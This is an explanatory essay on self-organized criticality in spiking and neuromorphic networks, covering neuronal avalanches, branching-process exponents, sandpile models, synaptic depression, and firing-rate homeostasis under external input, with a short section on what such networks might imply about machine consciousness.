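# Self-organized criticality through homeostatic plasticity in spiking and neuromorphic networks, and what it could show about machine consciousness

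## Avalanches, critical points and networks that tune themselves

Self-organized criticality is the tendency of some systems to move slowly, through their own dynamics, to a critical point, the boundary between two kinds of behaviour, and to stay there. In a network of neurons, the boundary usually lies between activity that dies out and activity that sustains itself. At this boundary, a nerve impulse usually triggers no others, sometimes starts a short burst of activity, and occasionally starts one that spreads through the whole network. Neuroscientists call these cascades neuronal avalanches. John Beggs and Dietmar Plenz first reported them in 2003, from slices and cultures of rat cortex on arrays of 60 electrodes. *Critical brain networks* reports that seven cultures produced about 58,000 avalanches an hour over 70 hours of recording, and that large avalanches were rarer than small ones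 in the regular proportion that physicists expect at a critical point.

Researchers have since looked for the same pattern in simulations, analog chips, films of nanowires and behaving animals. They may claim that a system produces avalanches with the right statistics, that it is close to a critical point, or that it brought itself there with nobody adjusting it. These claims are easy to confuse, but each needs its own evidence. *Theoretical foundations of studying criticality in the brain* (Tian, Tan and colleagues, 2023) explains that avalanche data alone cannot show whether a system tuned itself, because one also has to know the mechanism that produced the avalanches.

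### Spikes, synapses and loops

A neuron signals with brief electrical pulses called spikes. A spike travels down a branching fibre, the axon, and crosses to other neurons at contacts called synapses. Each synapse has a strength, or weight, which sets how far one incoming spike pushes the receiving neuron towards its firing threshold. If enough input arrives within a short window, the receiver crosses the threshold and fires a few milliseconds after the senders. The human brain has about 80 billion neurons with thousands of connections each (Zeraati, Priesemann and Levina, 2020, *Self-organization toward criticality by synaptic plasticity*). Modellers commonly make 80% of the neurons in a cortical network excitatory, meaning that their spikes push other neurons towards firing, and 20% inhibitory, with the opposite effect.

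A synapse carries signals in one direction, but chains of synapses often lead back to the neuron where they began. A network with such loops is called recurrent, and activity in it can outlast whatever triggered it. How long the activity lasts depends on how strongly the neurons drive one another.

Hesse and Gross (2014), in *Self-organized criticality as a fundamental property of neural systems*, show this with a very crude model. Each node has z outgoing links on average, and each link passes activity on with probability p before the sender falls silent again. All activity eventually dies if pz is below 1, but above 1 a steady fraction 1 − 1/(pz) of the nodes stays active, which is a fifth of them at pz = 1.25. Physicists call pz the control parameter and the active fraction the order parameter. On a plot of the active fraction against pz, the line is flat at zero until pz = 1 and then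 turns sharply upward, and that corner is the critical point of a continuous phase transition.

Disturbances also fade more slowly as pz approaches 1. In this model, the half-life of a small disturbance is about 7 time steps at pz = 0.9 and about 69 at pz = 0.99. The corner is sharp only in an infinite network and rounded in a finite one, so at most we could expect a brain to stay in a small region where its behaviour is nearly critical.

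### One spike and its descendants

The standard model of a single avalanche is the branching process, which dates from the nineteenth century, when Francis Galton worked with the mathematician Henry Watson to explain why prominent families die out. *Criticality and self-organization in branching processes* (Corral and Font-Clos, 2012) recounts this history and derives the results that follow.

Put spikes in place of sons. Each spike causes a random number of further spikes in the next time step, independently of all the others, and the average of that number is the branching parameter m. One initial spike leads on average to m spikes after one step, m² after two, and so on. The mean size of the whole avalanche, counting the first spike, is therefore

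1 + m + m² + m³ + … = 1/(1 − m).

The mean avalanche size is 10 spikes at m = 0.9 and 100 at m = 0.99. The process is subcritical when m is below 1, critical at m = 1 and supercritical above it. A supercritical avalanche has some chance of never ending. At m = 1 every avalanche still ends, but the mean size is infinite because very large avalanches, though rare, happen often enough to keep the average from converging.

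How rare they are can be worked out by counting. Suppose that every neuron has two targets and makes each of them fire with probability p, so that m = 2p. An avalanche of s spikes is then a tree with s − 1 successful transmissions, since every spike but the first had a cause. Out of 2s attempts that leaves s + 1 failures. Any particular tree of this size has probability p^(s−1) × (1 − p)^(s+1). The number of different trees with s spikes is what mathematicians call a Catalan number, and for large s it grows in proportion to 4^s / s^(3/2). Multiplying the two gives, up to a constant,

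P(s) ∝ [4p(1 − p)]^s / s^(3/2).

The term in square brackets is less than 1 for every p except 1/2, so raising it to the power s cuts off large avalanches exponentially. At p = 1/2, where m = 1, the term equals 1 and the cut-off disappears. The distribution is then a power law, meaning that probability falls as a fixed power of size, here with size exponent a = 3/2. An avalanche ten times as large is about 32 times rarer, whether the size goes from 10 spikes to 100 or from 1,000 to 10,000.

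Just below the critical point, the cut-off lies near 1/(1 − m)² spikes, which is about 100 for m = 0.9 and 10,000 for m = 0.99. If a recording contains only avalanches well below 10,000 spikes, it is very hard to tell m = 0.99 from m = 1.

To find the duration exponent, let Q be the probability that an avalanche started by one spike is still running after a time t. At criticality, an active neuron is as likely to fall silent as to activate a second one. If it falls silent, the chance of survival drops to 0. If it activates another neuron, there are two independent lines of activity, and the chance that at least one survives is 2Q − Q². The average of the two outcomes is Q − Q²/2, which is Q²/2 less than Q. Q therefore declines at a rate proportional to Q², so it falls off as 1/t. The probability that an avalanche ends at time t is given by the steepness of this curve, which falls off as 1/t²,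 so the duration exponent is b = 2.

Neither exponent depends on the assumption of two targets. Garcia-Millan, Pausch and colleagues (2018) proved in *Field-theoretic approach to the universality of branching processes* that near the critical point, only the rate of events and the mean and spread of the number of descendants matter. This is one reason researchers apply such a simple model to tissue as complicated as cortex.

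The branching model assumes that the branches of an avalanche never run into each other. On a flat grid where units reach only their neighbours, they do collide, and the exponents are smaller. In *Structural versus dynamical origins of mean-field behavior in a self-organized critical model* (2015), adding more local connections to such a grid left the exponents unchanged, while random noise in the synapses brought them to the branching values of 3/2 and 2. *Self-organization without conservation* (2010) offers another reason to expect these values in cortical networks, namely their high interconnection.

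### From a recording to a number

Recordings contain only spike times from a small sample of the neurons, so researchers can't see which spike caused which, as they can in the mathematical model. They usually divide time into bins a few milliseconds wide and mark as active every bin in which at least one neuron fired. An avalanche is an unbroken run of active bins with a silent bin on either side. Its duration is the number of bins and its size is the number of spikes, although some studies measure size by counting active neurons or electrodes instead.

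If the network is so busy that no bin is silent, the analyst sets a threshold and counts only the activity above it. *The recovery of parabolic avalanches in spatially subsampled neuronal networks at criticality* used a threshold because outside input made about 20 of the one million simulated neurons fire at every time step.

Zeraati and colleagues warn that bin width, threshold and input strength can all change the estimated exponents. Wide bins merge separate avalanches, and narrow ones split a single avalanche. Recording only some of the neurons also distorts the estimates, because an avalanche that passes through unrecorded cells looks like silence. *Brain, Rain and Forest Fires* (2021) cites reports of exponents of 3/2 and 2 from brain activity at very different scales, but notes that they are hard to determine accurately. Some more recent evidence, mentioned in *Time-dependent branching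 processes* (2020), points to a reverberating regime, in which activity is slightly subcritical and input echoes for hundreds of milliseconds before it fades.

Beggs and Plenz estimated m directly, without using the exponents, by dividing the number of active electrodes in one bin by the number in the bin before. They found a ratio close to 1, which Hesse and Gross consider relatively weak evidence of criticality. The measured ratio is also 1 in a supercritical network that has reached a steady level of activity, because each active neuron there replaces itself once on average.

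A more demanding test uses sizes and durations together. At a critical point the mean size of avalanches that last a time T should grow as a power of T. Call this power the growth exponent, g. Its value follows from the other two. The chance that an avalanche outlasts T falls as T^−(b−1), and the chance that it exceeds a size s falls as s^−(a−1). If size goes as T^g, these describe the same avalanches and have to agree, which requires

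g = (b − 1)/(a − 1).

For the branching process, this exponent is (2 − 1)/(3/2 − 1) = 2. The average activity in a critical avalanche lasting T steps follows a parabola whose height is proportional to T, so the area under it, which is the avalanche's average size, grows as T².

The deviation from criticality coefficient (DCC) is the absolute difference between the fitted growth exponent and the one this formula predicts, as *Critical dynamics arise during structured information presentation* defines it for cultured neurons. If the measured exponents are a = 1.7 and b = 1.9, the formula predicts 0.9/0.7, or about 1.29, so a fitted growth exponent of 1.20 gives a DCC of 0.09. The DCC can therefore be small even when a and b are far from 3/2 and 2. A small DCC shows that the three measured exponents are consistent with one another, but not whether the system is a branching process.

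Researchers disagree about how strongly the exponent relation indicates criticality. In WashU's *Brain tunes itself to criticality, maximizing information processing*, a news release about recordings from mice, the neuroscientist Keith Hengen called the relation "the only true signature of criticality". *Microscale Neuronal Activity Collectively Drives Chaotic and Inflexible Dynamics at the Macroscale* uses the same measure but cautions that random systems can also satisfy the relation. This caution seems right, so a low DCC is better treated as one piece of evidence among several.

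### The sandpile

Nothing so far explains why m should be 1. In the branching process, someone has to set it to that value, and even a slight error spoils the power law. Bak, Tang and Wiesenfeld (1987), in *Self-Organized Criticality*, proposed a system that needs no such tuning. Pruessner, in *The Physics of Fractals*, dates the field from their paper.

Their model is a square grid with a whole number on each site, which can be pictured as the local steepness of a sandpile. When a site's number exceeds a threshold, the site topples, losing 4 units and adding 1 to each of its four neighbours. This may push a neighbour over the threshold and make it topple too. Units leave the system only at the edges. The three physicists started the grid far above threshold, let it come to rest, then nudged single sites and counted how many others each nudge affected. The counts followed a power law over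 about two orders of magnitude, with an exponent of 0.98 in two dimensions and 1.35 in three. These exponents differ from 3/2 because the grids are low-dimensional. More important for later work, the critical state was an attractor, which the system reached from a distant starting point without fine-tuning of any parameter.

Corral and Font-Clos describe a simplified sandpile that shows how avalanches can adjust the parameter that controls their size. Each of N sites can hold one grain. A site that receives a second grain topples, passing both to sites chosen at random, and occasionally a grain leaves the system. If p is the fraction of sites that already hold a grain, a moving grain causes a toppling with probability p. Each toppling sends out two grains, so it causes m = 2p further topplings on average. Grains are added one at a time, each after the previous avalanche has finished. Every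 added grain raises p by 1/N and every lost grain lowers it by 1/N. When p is below one half, avalanches are small, few grains leave and p slowly rises. When p is above one half, large avalanches remove many grains and p falls. The two effects balance at p = 1/2, where m = 1.

This works because grains are conserved except where they leave the system, and a new grain is added only after all movement has stopped, but neither condition holds in networks of neurons.

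A firing neuron does not pass on a fixed number of spikes, and a neuron's built-up voltage leaks away even if it never fires. Tian and colleagues argue that such losses throughout the network rule out self-organized criticality in the strict sense. Each avalanche drains the network and pushes it below the critical point. The network then recovers, often overshooting, and so hovers around that point. Placing it exactly there would take additional adjustment from outside. Physicists call this hovering self-organized quasi-criticality, and Tian and colleagues expect it to be more common in brains than the strict form.

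Senses, other brain areas and spontaneous firing also keep adding spikes while earlier avalanches are still running, so analysts need bins and thresholds to separate the avalanches in a recording. In the model from *Homeostatic plasticity and external input shape neural network dynamics* (Zierenberg, Wilting and Priesemann, 2018), total activity grows without limit if each spike triggers exactly one more (m = 1) and new spikes keep arriving. A network that receives steady input and holds a steady average rate must therefore have m somewhat below 1.

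### Plasticity at three speeds

Synapses change with use, unlike the sandpile's fixed toppling rule. This plasticity can provide the feedback that conservation provides in the sandpile, though its effect depends greatly on how fast it acts.

Short-term depression is the fastest kind. A synapse holds a limited supply of transmitter, the chemical that carries the signal across, and each spike uses up a fraction of what remains. If the fraction is one fifth, five spikes in quick succession leave about a third of the supply. The supply takes between a fraction of a second and a few seconds to recover. A large avalanche therefore weakens the connections it travelled along, which makes another large one unlikely until they recover.

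Spike-timing-dependent plasticity (STDP) makes lasting changes to synapses. If the sending neuron repeatedly fires just before the receiving one, the synapse strengthens, and if it repeatedly fires just after, the synapse weakens. The rule responds to pairs of spikes and has no target for overall activity, so networks that learn this way usually need another mechanism to keep them stable.

Homeostatic plasticity often fills that role, acting over hours to days. When a neuron's firing rate stays below its target, the excitatory synapses onto it strengthen or the cell becomes easier to excite. When the rate stays above the target, the reverse happens. In one form, synaptic scaling, all of a neuron's incoming synapses change by a common factor, which preserves their relative strengths. The adjustment depends only on the neuron's own rate, not on m or a critical point, so a network under homeostatic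 control may settle near criticality or well away from it, depending on what else acts on it.

Zeraati and colleagues suggest classifying plasticity rules by what happens when they are switched off. If a slow rule has brought a network to the critical point, the network stays there after the rule stops. With short-term depression, the connection strengths swing back and forth as long as the rule operates, so freezing them at an arbitrary moment will almost certainly leave them away from their critical value. Both kinds of network can produce power-law avalanches while the rule is running.

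### The link to consciousness

Consciousness here means subjective experience, which a system has if there is something it is like to be that system. Some researchers hold that conscious brains operate near criticality, which has led to studies of how anaesthetics alter critical dynamics. *Differential effects of propofol and ketamine on critical brain dynamics*, for example, compares two drugs. Brains alone are a poor test of the idea because their critical dynamics always come with a body, a history of learning and the other features of an animal. An engineered network that reaches the critical point by itself can have the dynamics with little of the rest. Anyone who thinks criticality explains consciousness then has to decide whether such a machine is a candidate for experience and, if it is not, say what it lacks.

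## Simulations with short-term synaptic depression

A sandpile finds its critical point because grains are conserved. In *Dynamical Synapses Causing Self-Organized Criticality in Neural Networks*, Levina, Herrmann and Geisel (2007) looked for a substitute for this conservation in short-term depression. Herrmann and two other colleagues had studied a similar network in 2002 with synapses of fixed strength, which produced power-law avalanches only when they set the strength to one particular value. With depression, the network produced them over a much wider range of values.

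### How the model works

The network has N neurons, each connected to all the others. Every neuron has a voltage between 0 and a threshold of 1. The simulation repeatedly picks a neuron at random and raises its voltage a little, by 0.025 in a network of 300. A neuron that reaches the threshold fires. Its own voltage then drops by 1 and every other neuron's voltage rises by uJ/N, which may make more neurons fire. Outside input pauses until the avalanche is over, so it is always clear which spikes belong to it.

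J stands for a synapse's supply of transmitter and u for the fraction that one spike releases, usually 0.2 in these simulations. Each spike therefore lowers J by uJ. Between spikes, J recovers towards a resting value J_rest at the rate

dJ/dt = (J_rest − J)/τ_J,

where τ_J is the recovery time.

The product uJ, which I'll call the coupling, is also the branching parameter m. Between avalanches the voltages are spread roughly evenly between 0 and 1, so a spike that raises every neuron's voltage by uJ/N takes a fraction uJ/N of the N neurons over the threshold, causing uJ further spikes on average. If the synapses have a fixed strength, the critical coupling is 1 in an infinite network and slightly less in a small one. At a coupling of 1, a spike adds exactly as much voltage to the network as the firing neuron loses, so voltage is conserved, like the grains in the sandpile.

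The modellers choose only the coupling of fully rested synapses, α = uJ_rest. The actual coupling lies below α by an amount that depends on how much the neurons fire.

### Why the coupling moves towards its critical value

Suppose that a neuron fires r times a second. Its synapses lose urJ of transmitter per second and regain (J_rest − J)/τ_J. The supply is steady when the two are equal, which gives

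J = J_rest/(1 + u r τ_J).

If u = 0.2, the recovery time is 0.5 seconds and the firing rate is 10 spikes a second, then u r τ_J = 1 and J is half its resting value. A network built with twice the critical coupling (α = 2) would therefore have exactly the critical coupling at this firing rate. The formula treats transmitter loss as continuous. For perfectly regular spikes, Levina and colleagues' more exact expression gives a J of 53% of its resting value just before each spike.

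The network returns to 10 spikes a second on its own. If the neurons fire more slowly, their synapses recover until the coupling exceeds 1, avalanches get larger and the rate rises. If they fire faster, the synapses weaken and the rate falls. With the same u and τ_J, a network with α = 1.5 would balance at 5 spikes a second and one with α = 3 at 20. A network with α below 1 has no such balance, because its coupling is below 1 even when the synapses are fully rested, and depression can only lower it.

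The feedback also acts from one avalanche to the next. A large avalanche depletes the synapses, and the coupling then strengthens during the small avalanches that follow until another large one becomes likely.

In simulations with 300 neurons, avalanche sizes looked subcritical for α below 1.3 and followed an approximate power law near 1.4. Above 1.6 they looked supercritical, with a substantial share of avalanches spreading through the whole network. The range of α that gave a good power law widened as the network grew from 500 neurons to 1,000. Levina and colleagues calculated the average coupling in an infinitely large network and found that it equals 1 for every α of 1 or more. They concluded that such a network is critical throughout this range.

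They also tried less idealized versions. Networks in which only some pairs of neurons were connected gave the same results once they rescaled the synaptic strengths. When they let the voltages leak away and added a constant current to compensate, the avalanches still followed a power law, but its exponent rose from about 1.5 to nearly 2 as the leak became stronger. Other evidence from leaky neurons is weaker. Zeraati and colleagues mention a study that found criticality in such a network with depression, but it defined avalanches in a way that was later found to give power laws in clearly non-critical systems too.

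### Facilitation and sudden transitions

At some synapses, recent spikes also cause facilitation, a brief strengthening of the synapse. Calcium builds up in the sending neuron and increases the fraction u that the next spike releases. *Phase transitions towards criticality in a neural system with adaptive interactions* (Levina, Herrmann and Geisel, 2009) studies synapses with both depression and facilitation.

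Such synapses can get stronger as the firing rate rises from zero, then weaker at high rates. For example, suppose u rests at 0.1 and takes 1 second to decay after a spike, while J recovers in 0.1 seconds. The standard equations then give a coupling of about 0.10 J_rest in a silent network, 0.36 J_rest at 10 spikes a second and 0.16 J_rest at 50. If the critical coupling is 0.2 J_rest, a quiet network stays subcritical because its synapses have only half the necessary strength. But if input pushes the rate above about 1.3 spikes a second, the coupling passes the critical value and activity grows until depression brings the coupling back down to that value, at about 38 spikes a second. The same network can therefore remain either quiet or active.

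Levina and colleagues showed analytically that a self-organized critical phase and a subcritical phase can coexist in this way, and that changing the intensity of noisy input can switch the network between them. The phases meet at a cusp bifurcation. A system near a cusp can have three equilibria, which merge and vanish in pairs as its parameters change (Guckenheimer and Kuznetsov, 2007, *Cusp bifurcation*). When the network's current equilibrium vanishes, activity jumps to another level, and reversing the change slightly won't bring it back. In a conference abstract, *Synchronized inputs induce switching to criticality in a neural network* (2009), Levina and the same colleagues suggest that this switching might explain the up and down states of prefrontal cortex, periods of high and low activity.

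Self-organized criticality in the usual sense needs a continuous transition. Spiking networks don't always have one, and synaptic depression can't bring a network to a critical point if it doesn't. *Impact of heavy-tailed synaptic strength distributions on self-sustained activity in networks* (2026) found the relevant kind of transition only in networks whose synaptic strengths had a heavy-tailed distribution, in which extremely strong synapses are much more common than under a bell curve. Even in those networks, the transition was continuous only on one side of a tricritical point, and noise turned it into a gradual change.

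### The objection that the network only hovers

Three years after the first model appeared, Bonachela, Muñoz and two colleagues disputed its main conclusion in *Self-organization without conservation*. They simulated the same equations with up to 3,000 neurons. At 1,000 neurons they compared α = 0.9, 1.4 and 1.9. In all three cases the small avalanches followed a power law with an exponent close to 1.5, so fitting an exponent to them would not have distinguished the cases. Only the large avalanches differed, being too rare at 0.9 and too common at 1.9. The distribution at 1.4 also had a cut-off, but it moved to larger sizes as the network grew, as it should at a critical point.

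They also found that the average coupling rose steadily between large avalanches and dropped abruptly during them, in a sawtooth pattern. These swings stayed just as wide in larger networks, though they should shrink with network size if the network were settling on a critical point. With 2,000 neurons and α = 1.4, the coupling averaged about 0.88, and only the top of its range reached the critical value of about 0.95. For smaller α it never reached that value. For larger α the network was supercritical during part of each cycle and subcritical during the rest.

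Bonachela and colleagues accept the calculation that the coupling, measured at the moments when neurons fire, averages 1 over a wide range of α, but they object to treating this average as a constant. The coupling rises over several avalanches, passes 1 and then drops sharply in a large one. Treating the average as a constant would be legitimate if the coupling instead varied at random from avalanche to avalanche. At α = 4 the average was still very close to 1, but there was an excess of huge avalanches at every network size they tried.

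Another reason not to take an average branching parameter of 1 as proof of criticality is that some networks with depression have their critical point at a different value. *Mechanisms of self-organized quasicriticality in neuronal networks models* (Kinouchi, Pazzini and Copelli, 2020) reports that the critical point can lie at an average of about 1.1 when each neuron has a limited number of neighbours. This is probably because the neurons that fire most have the most depleted synapses, so an average over all neurons overstates how well activity spreads.

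The underlying problem is that the model does not conserve voltage. A spike removes one unit from the neuron that fired and distributes uJ units among the others, and because J keeps changing, the two amounts are equal only momentarily. The simulations are strong evidence that the model is an example of self-organized quasi-criticality.

### Is hovering good enough?

Kinouchi and colleagues give the usual reply, that the criticality in these models is imperfect but sufficient to account for the experiments. *Self-organization without conservation* gives some support to this view. In networks of more than 700 neurons, values of α between 1 and 1.4 gave avalanche sizes compatible with those Beggs and Plenz had recorded, although the networks were subcritical below 1.4. This helps the model as an account of those recordings, but it also means that the recordings can't show whether the tissue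 was critical.

The feedback removes the need to tune the coupling by hand, but α, u and τ_J still need suitable values. Kinouchi and colleagues argue that coarse tuning is enough. Roughly, α should lie between 1 and 2 and recovery should take more than 1,000 times as long as a spike, while u can be almost anything between 0 and 1. They point out that the sandpile is also demanding, because it needs exact conservation and an infinitely slow supply of grains. They also quote Hernandez-Urbina and Herrmann's argument that a system organizes itself if only the system changes the parameter that controls the transition. Here, someone designs the feedback but does not then adjust the coupling. This criterion seems reasonable, though it concerns how the coupling changes and leaves open how close to critical it ends up.

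There is some evidence that depression could play this role in living tissue. Clawson, Wright and colleagues (2017), in *Adaptation towards scale-free dynamics improves cortical stimulus discrimination*, recorded from the visual cortex of 14 turtle brains, removed with the eyes attached, while showing films to the eyes. In the first second there were many very large avalanches. From two to five seconds after the film began, avalanche sizes followed a power law with an exponent of about 1.8. A simulated network changed in the same way when depression weakened its synapses by about 10%. When the researchers made depression 100 times stronger, the synapses lost about half their strength and the simulated network became clearly subcritical. Depression can therefore overshoot, so its strength needs at least coarse tuning. The match shows that depression would be enough to produce the effect in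 the turtles, but doesn't establish that it did. Clawson and colleagues mention adaptation in the retina and changes in inhibition as other possible contributors.

In the original simulations, the recovery time τ_J was ten time steps multiplied by the number of neurons, so synapses in a larger network took longer to recover. Kinouchi and colleagues call this very unrealistic. If the recovery time stays fixed, the swings in coupling shrink as the network grows, and the coupling settles slightly above its critical value.

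### Adapting the neuron instead of the synapse

A fully connected network of 10,000 neurons has about 100 million synapses, each of which needs its own equation. In *Phase transitions and self-organized criticality in networks of stochastic spiking neurons*, Brochini, de Andrade Costa and colleagues (2016) needed only 10,000, because they kept the synapses fixed and let each neuron's gain adapt. In their model, a neuron with voltage V fires with probability ΓV, up to a maximum of 1, where Γ is the gain. Each spike reduces the neuron's gain by a fraction u, and the gain then recovers towards a resting value A. Spike-frequency adaptation in real neurons is similar: they respond less readily after a period of firing.

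Here it is easy to work out where the network settles. In the simplest case, in which neurons keep no voltage from one time step to the next, the critical gain Γ_c is 1/W, where W is the total strength of the synapses onto a neuron. Above this value, a fraction 1 − Γ_c/Γ of the neurons fires at each step. The average gain lost per step is uΓ times this fraction, or u(Γ − Γ_c), and the gain recovered is (A − Γ)/τ, where τ is the recovery time in steps. Setting these equal gives

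Γ = Γ_c + (A − Γ_c)/(1 + uτ).

If A is 10% above the critical gain, u = 1, and recovery takes 100 one-millisecond steps, the network settles about 0.1% above the critical point. It would reach the critical point only if recovery were infinitely slow.

In the simulations, the average gain approached its critical value from several starting points. Avalanche sizes followed a power law with an exponent of 3/2, apart from a surplus of very large avalanches, which fits a slightly supercritical network. Brochini and colleagues call this self-organized supercriticality and regard it as close enough to criticality to explain the avalanches in recordings. Like the synaptic version, theirs works only if the transition is continuous. If a neuron can't fire until its voltage passes a positive threshold, activity jumps suddenly as the synapses get stronger.

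### Switching the plasticity off

A network with synaptic depression will almost certainly fail the switch-off test that Zeraati and colleagues proposed, which checks whether a network remains critical once its plasticity stops. Large networks are the most likely to fail, because even a tiny error in the coupling greatly changes their avalanches.

We can use the numbers from *Self-organization without conservation* to estimate the effect of freezing the coupling. For a very large network frozen at 0.88, the branching process predicts a mean avalanche of about 8 spikes and a cut-off near 70. If the coupling were frozen above 1, just before a large avalanche, activity could continue forever because this model has no leak.

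Levina and colleagues replaced every synapse in a network of 100 neurons with a fixed one at the long-run average strength. The fixed network's avalanches fitted a power law as well as the original's, with the same exponent. But in a network this small, avalanches soon run out of neurons, which hides small errors in the coupling. Someone also has to measure the average and set the synapses to it, and self-organization was supposed to make such outside adjustment unnecessary.

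The test would be less clear-cut if the recovery time did not grow with the network. The swings would then be small in a large network, and freezing the gains in the example above would leave the network about 0.1% over the critical point. Strictly speaking, it would fail the test, but its finite avalanches would follow a power law up to roughly a million spikes.

Recordings may offer a clue to whether plasticity is active, even when it can't be stopped. Depression makes each avalanche depend on earlier ones, producing correlations between the sizes of successive avalanches and the pauses between them. Zeraati and colleagues note that neuronal data contain similar correlations. A network with fixed connections would lack this source of correlation, although its neurons' voltages could still carry some memory from one avalanche to the next.

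## Simulations with firing-rate homeostasis and external input

Short-term depression fails the switch-off test because it acts about as fast as the avalanches. Homeostatic plasticity takes hours or days, so a network should behave much the same just after the plasticity is switched off as just before. There is also a simple argument that homeostatic plasticity should lead to the critical point. For a network's firing rate to stay steady, each spike must on average cause exactly one more (m = 1). Zeraati and colleagues say this is why modellers came to see homeostasis as a leading candidate for tuning networks to criticality.

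The argument assumes that every spike was caused by an earlier spike in the same network. The depression models nearly satisfied this assumption by pausing the input during avalanches. A brain receives input continuously, so a steady firing rate requires m to be below 1. Zierenberg and colleagues calculated how far below 1 it must be. In their simulations, the same homeostatic rule produced activity ranging from irregular firing to network-wide bursts, depending on how much input the network received.

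### The model

The network has 10,000 excitatory neurons and runs in time steps of Δt = 1 millisecond. Each neuron receives external input, which makes it fire at random times, at a rate of h per second. This input represents signals from the senses and other brain areas, as well as spontaneous spikes. When a neuron fires, each neuron it connects to fires in the next step with probability α. Every neuron has its own α, which applies to all its incoming synapses, so changing α is a simple form of synaptic scaling.

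In each time step, α changes by

Δα = (r*Δt − s) × Δt/τ_hp,

where s is 1 if the neuron fired and 0 if it didn't, r* is the target rate and τ_hp sets the speed of homeostasis. The simulations typically used a target of 1 spike per second (1 Hz) and a τ_hp of 1,000 seconds. With these values, α rises by one billionth in every silent millisecond and falls by about one millionth with every spike. One spike therefore cancels out a thousand silent steps, and α stops drifting once the neuron fires once a second on average.

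Nothing in this rule refers to m or to a critical point.

### Where the network settles

Suppose that each neuron fires r times per second. External input causes h of these spikes. The others come from within the network, and since each spike causes m more on average, there are mr of them. The total is r = h + mr, which gives

r = h/(1 − m).

Homeostasis changes the synapses, and with them m, until r equals r*. Therefore

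m = 1 − h/r*.

The ratio h/r* is the share of spikes that come from external input. If external input supplies a tenth of the target rate, the network has to generate the other nine tenths, which requires m = 0.9.

The value of m also determines how long a disturbance lasts. The time it takes to shrink to about 37% (1/e) of its original size is the autocorrelation time,

τ = −Δt/ln m.

The table shows what these formulas predict for a target rate of 1 Hz and what the simulations produced when the neurons were very densely connected.

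| Input h | Predicted m | Predicted τ | Activity in the simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 Hz | 0 | 0 | Irregular |
| 0.1 Hz | 0.9 | 9.5 ms | Fluctuating, with short echoes |
| 0.01 Hz | 0.99 | 100 ms | Reverberating, close to critical |
| 0.001 Hz | 0.999 | 1 s | Bursting |

At 1 Hz, the input alone is enough to reach the target. Homeostasis weakens the synapses until they have almost no effect, and the neurons fire independently of one another. As the input gets weaker, the synapses strengthen to make up the difference, so each input spike leads to more activity.

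The network is in the reverberating regime when its autocorrelation time is a few hundred milliseconds. The sizes of small avalanches then roughly follow a power law, but large avalanches are rarer than a power law would give. With still less input, the size distribution approaches the power law with exponent 3/2 expected from a critical branching process, and it is closest just before bursting begins.

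The formula for m also held when Zierenberg and colleagues changed the wiring, as long as there was enough input to prevent bursting. They tried fixed random connections, connections redrawn at every step, and connections formed by simulated axons growing across a 5-millimetre square.

This is self-organization, since nobody sets m. But whether it leads to criticality depends on the input, which replaces m as the control parameter. Halving the input from 0.02 to 0.01 Hz only moves m from 0.98 to 0.99, but it doubles the autocorrelation time. Other researchers later tested the theory by changing the input to a network on an analog chip.

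Zierenberg and colleagues suggest that differences in input could explain why parts of the same brain seem to be at different distances from criticality. Activity recorded in the upper layers of cortex has looked critical, while activity in deeper layers appears to reverberate. The upper layers have more connections among themselves, whereas layer 4 is the main target of input from the thalamus, which relays sensory signals to the cortex.

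Goetz, Weerawongphrom and colleagues (2026), in *A Minimal Network of Brain Dynamics*, agree that constant input pushes self-organizing networks away from a true critical point. Their model has a sharp transition only when there is no input. With input, the network still has a region where it responds most strongly to small changes, but the location of that region depends on the strength of the input. They propose that the cortex stays near this region, a condition they call quasi-criticality, which differs from the hovering seen in models with synaptic depression. There is no reason to expect firing-rate homeostasis alone to keep a network near this region, because it responds only to the firing rate.

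### Why too little input causes bursts

According to the formula, m should approach 1 as the input disappears. In the simulations, the network began to burst instead, with long silences between bursts, and the average m rose above 1.

Homeostasis keeps strengthening synapses during silence, even after m has passed 1. In the densely connected network, each second of silence raises m by about 0.01. If h is 0.00001 Hz, the network of 10,000 neurons receives one input spike every 10 seconds on average, so m can rise by 0.1 before any activity corrects it.

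Even then, the next input spike often fails to start a burst. For a branching process with m = 1.1, about 82% of single spikes lead only to a small avalanche that dies out. Meanwhile m keeps rising, and at 1.5 the share is about 42%. When a burst does start, so many neurons fire that their synapses weaken quickly. If a tenth of the neurons fire in every millisecond, m falls by 0.1 in 100 milliseconds. The burst ends with the network well below the critical point, and m starts to rise slowly again.

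The result is a sawtooth pattern in m, much like that produced by synaptic depression. It shows in the avalanche sizes, which have a separate peak of very large avalanches besides the many small ones. The intervals between bursts also vary around a typical length. Very short intervals are rare because m takes time to recover, and very long ones are rare because the next input spikes soon start another burst.

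### How slow homeostasis has to be

Bursting begins when homeostasis is too fast to average out fluctuations in activity. These fluctuations last about 0.1 seconds at m = 0.99, 1 second at 0.999 and 10 seconds at 0.9999, and they lengthen without limit as m approaches 1. A homeostatic rule that reacts within a single fluctuation will strengthen synapses during a brief lull even if they were already strong enough, so they are too strong by the time activity picks up.

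Zierenberg and colleagues calculated that the autocorrelation time can't get much longer than τ_hp/k, where k is the average number of neurons each neuron connects to. τ_hp is divided by k because m is the sum of k probabilities, one for each neuron that a spike might activate. If they all rise together, m rises k times as fast as any one of them.

Bursting should therefore begin when the predicted autocorrelation time reaches this limit, which happens at about

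h/r* = kΔt/τ_hp.

With τ_hp = 1,000 seconds, the input threshold below which networks burst is 0.01 if every neuron connects to all 10,000 others, 0.001 if it connects to 1,000, and 0.0001 if it connects to 100, so no single threshold applies to all networks. Slower homeostasis also lowers the threshold, making it a hundred times lower at a τ_hp of 100,000 seconds, or about 28 hours.

The network can't reach m = 1 exactly under this rule. Any input keeps m below 1, and without input, homeostasis overshoots unless it is infinitely slow. The network gets closest just above the bursting threshold.

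If homeostasis were switched off, a reverberating network on one side of this threshold would stay almost exactly where it was, slightly subcritical, as long as its input stayed the same, while a bursting network on the other side would keep whatever value m had at that moment.

### Estimating the input from recordings

The same theory can be used to estimate how much input a piece of cortex receives. Combining the formulas for m and τ gives the share of spikes that come from outside:

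h/r = 1 − e^(−Δt/τ).

Zierenberg and colleagues applied this to recordings of 50 neurons in the visual cortex of a lightly anaesthetized cat, without visual stimulation, and to 31 recording channels in the hippocampus of a foraging rat. The cat's neurons fired about 7 times a second, with an autocorrelation time of about 0.2 seconds. In the rat, the firing rate was 11 times a second and the autocorrelation time was about 2 seconds. With a time step of 1 millisecond, these values imply an input to each neuron of 0.035 spikes per second in the cat and 0.0055 in the rat.

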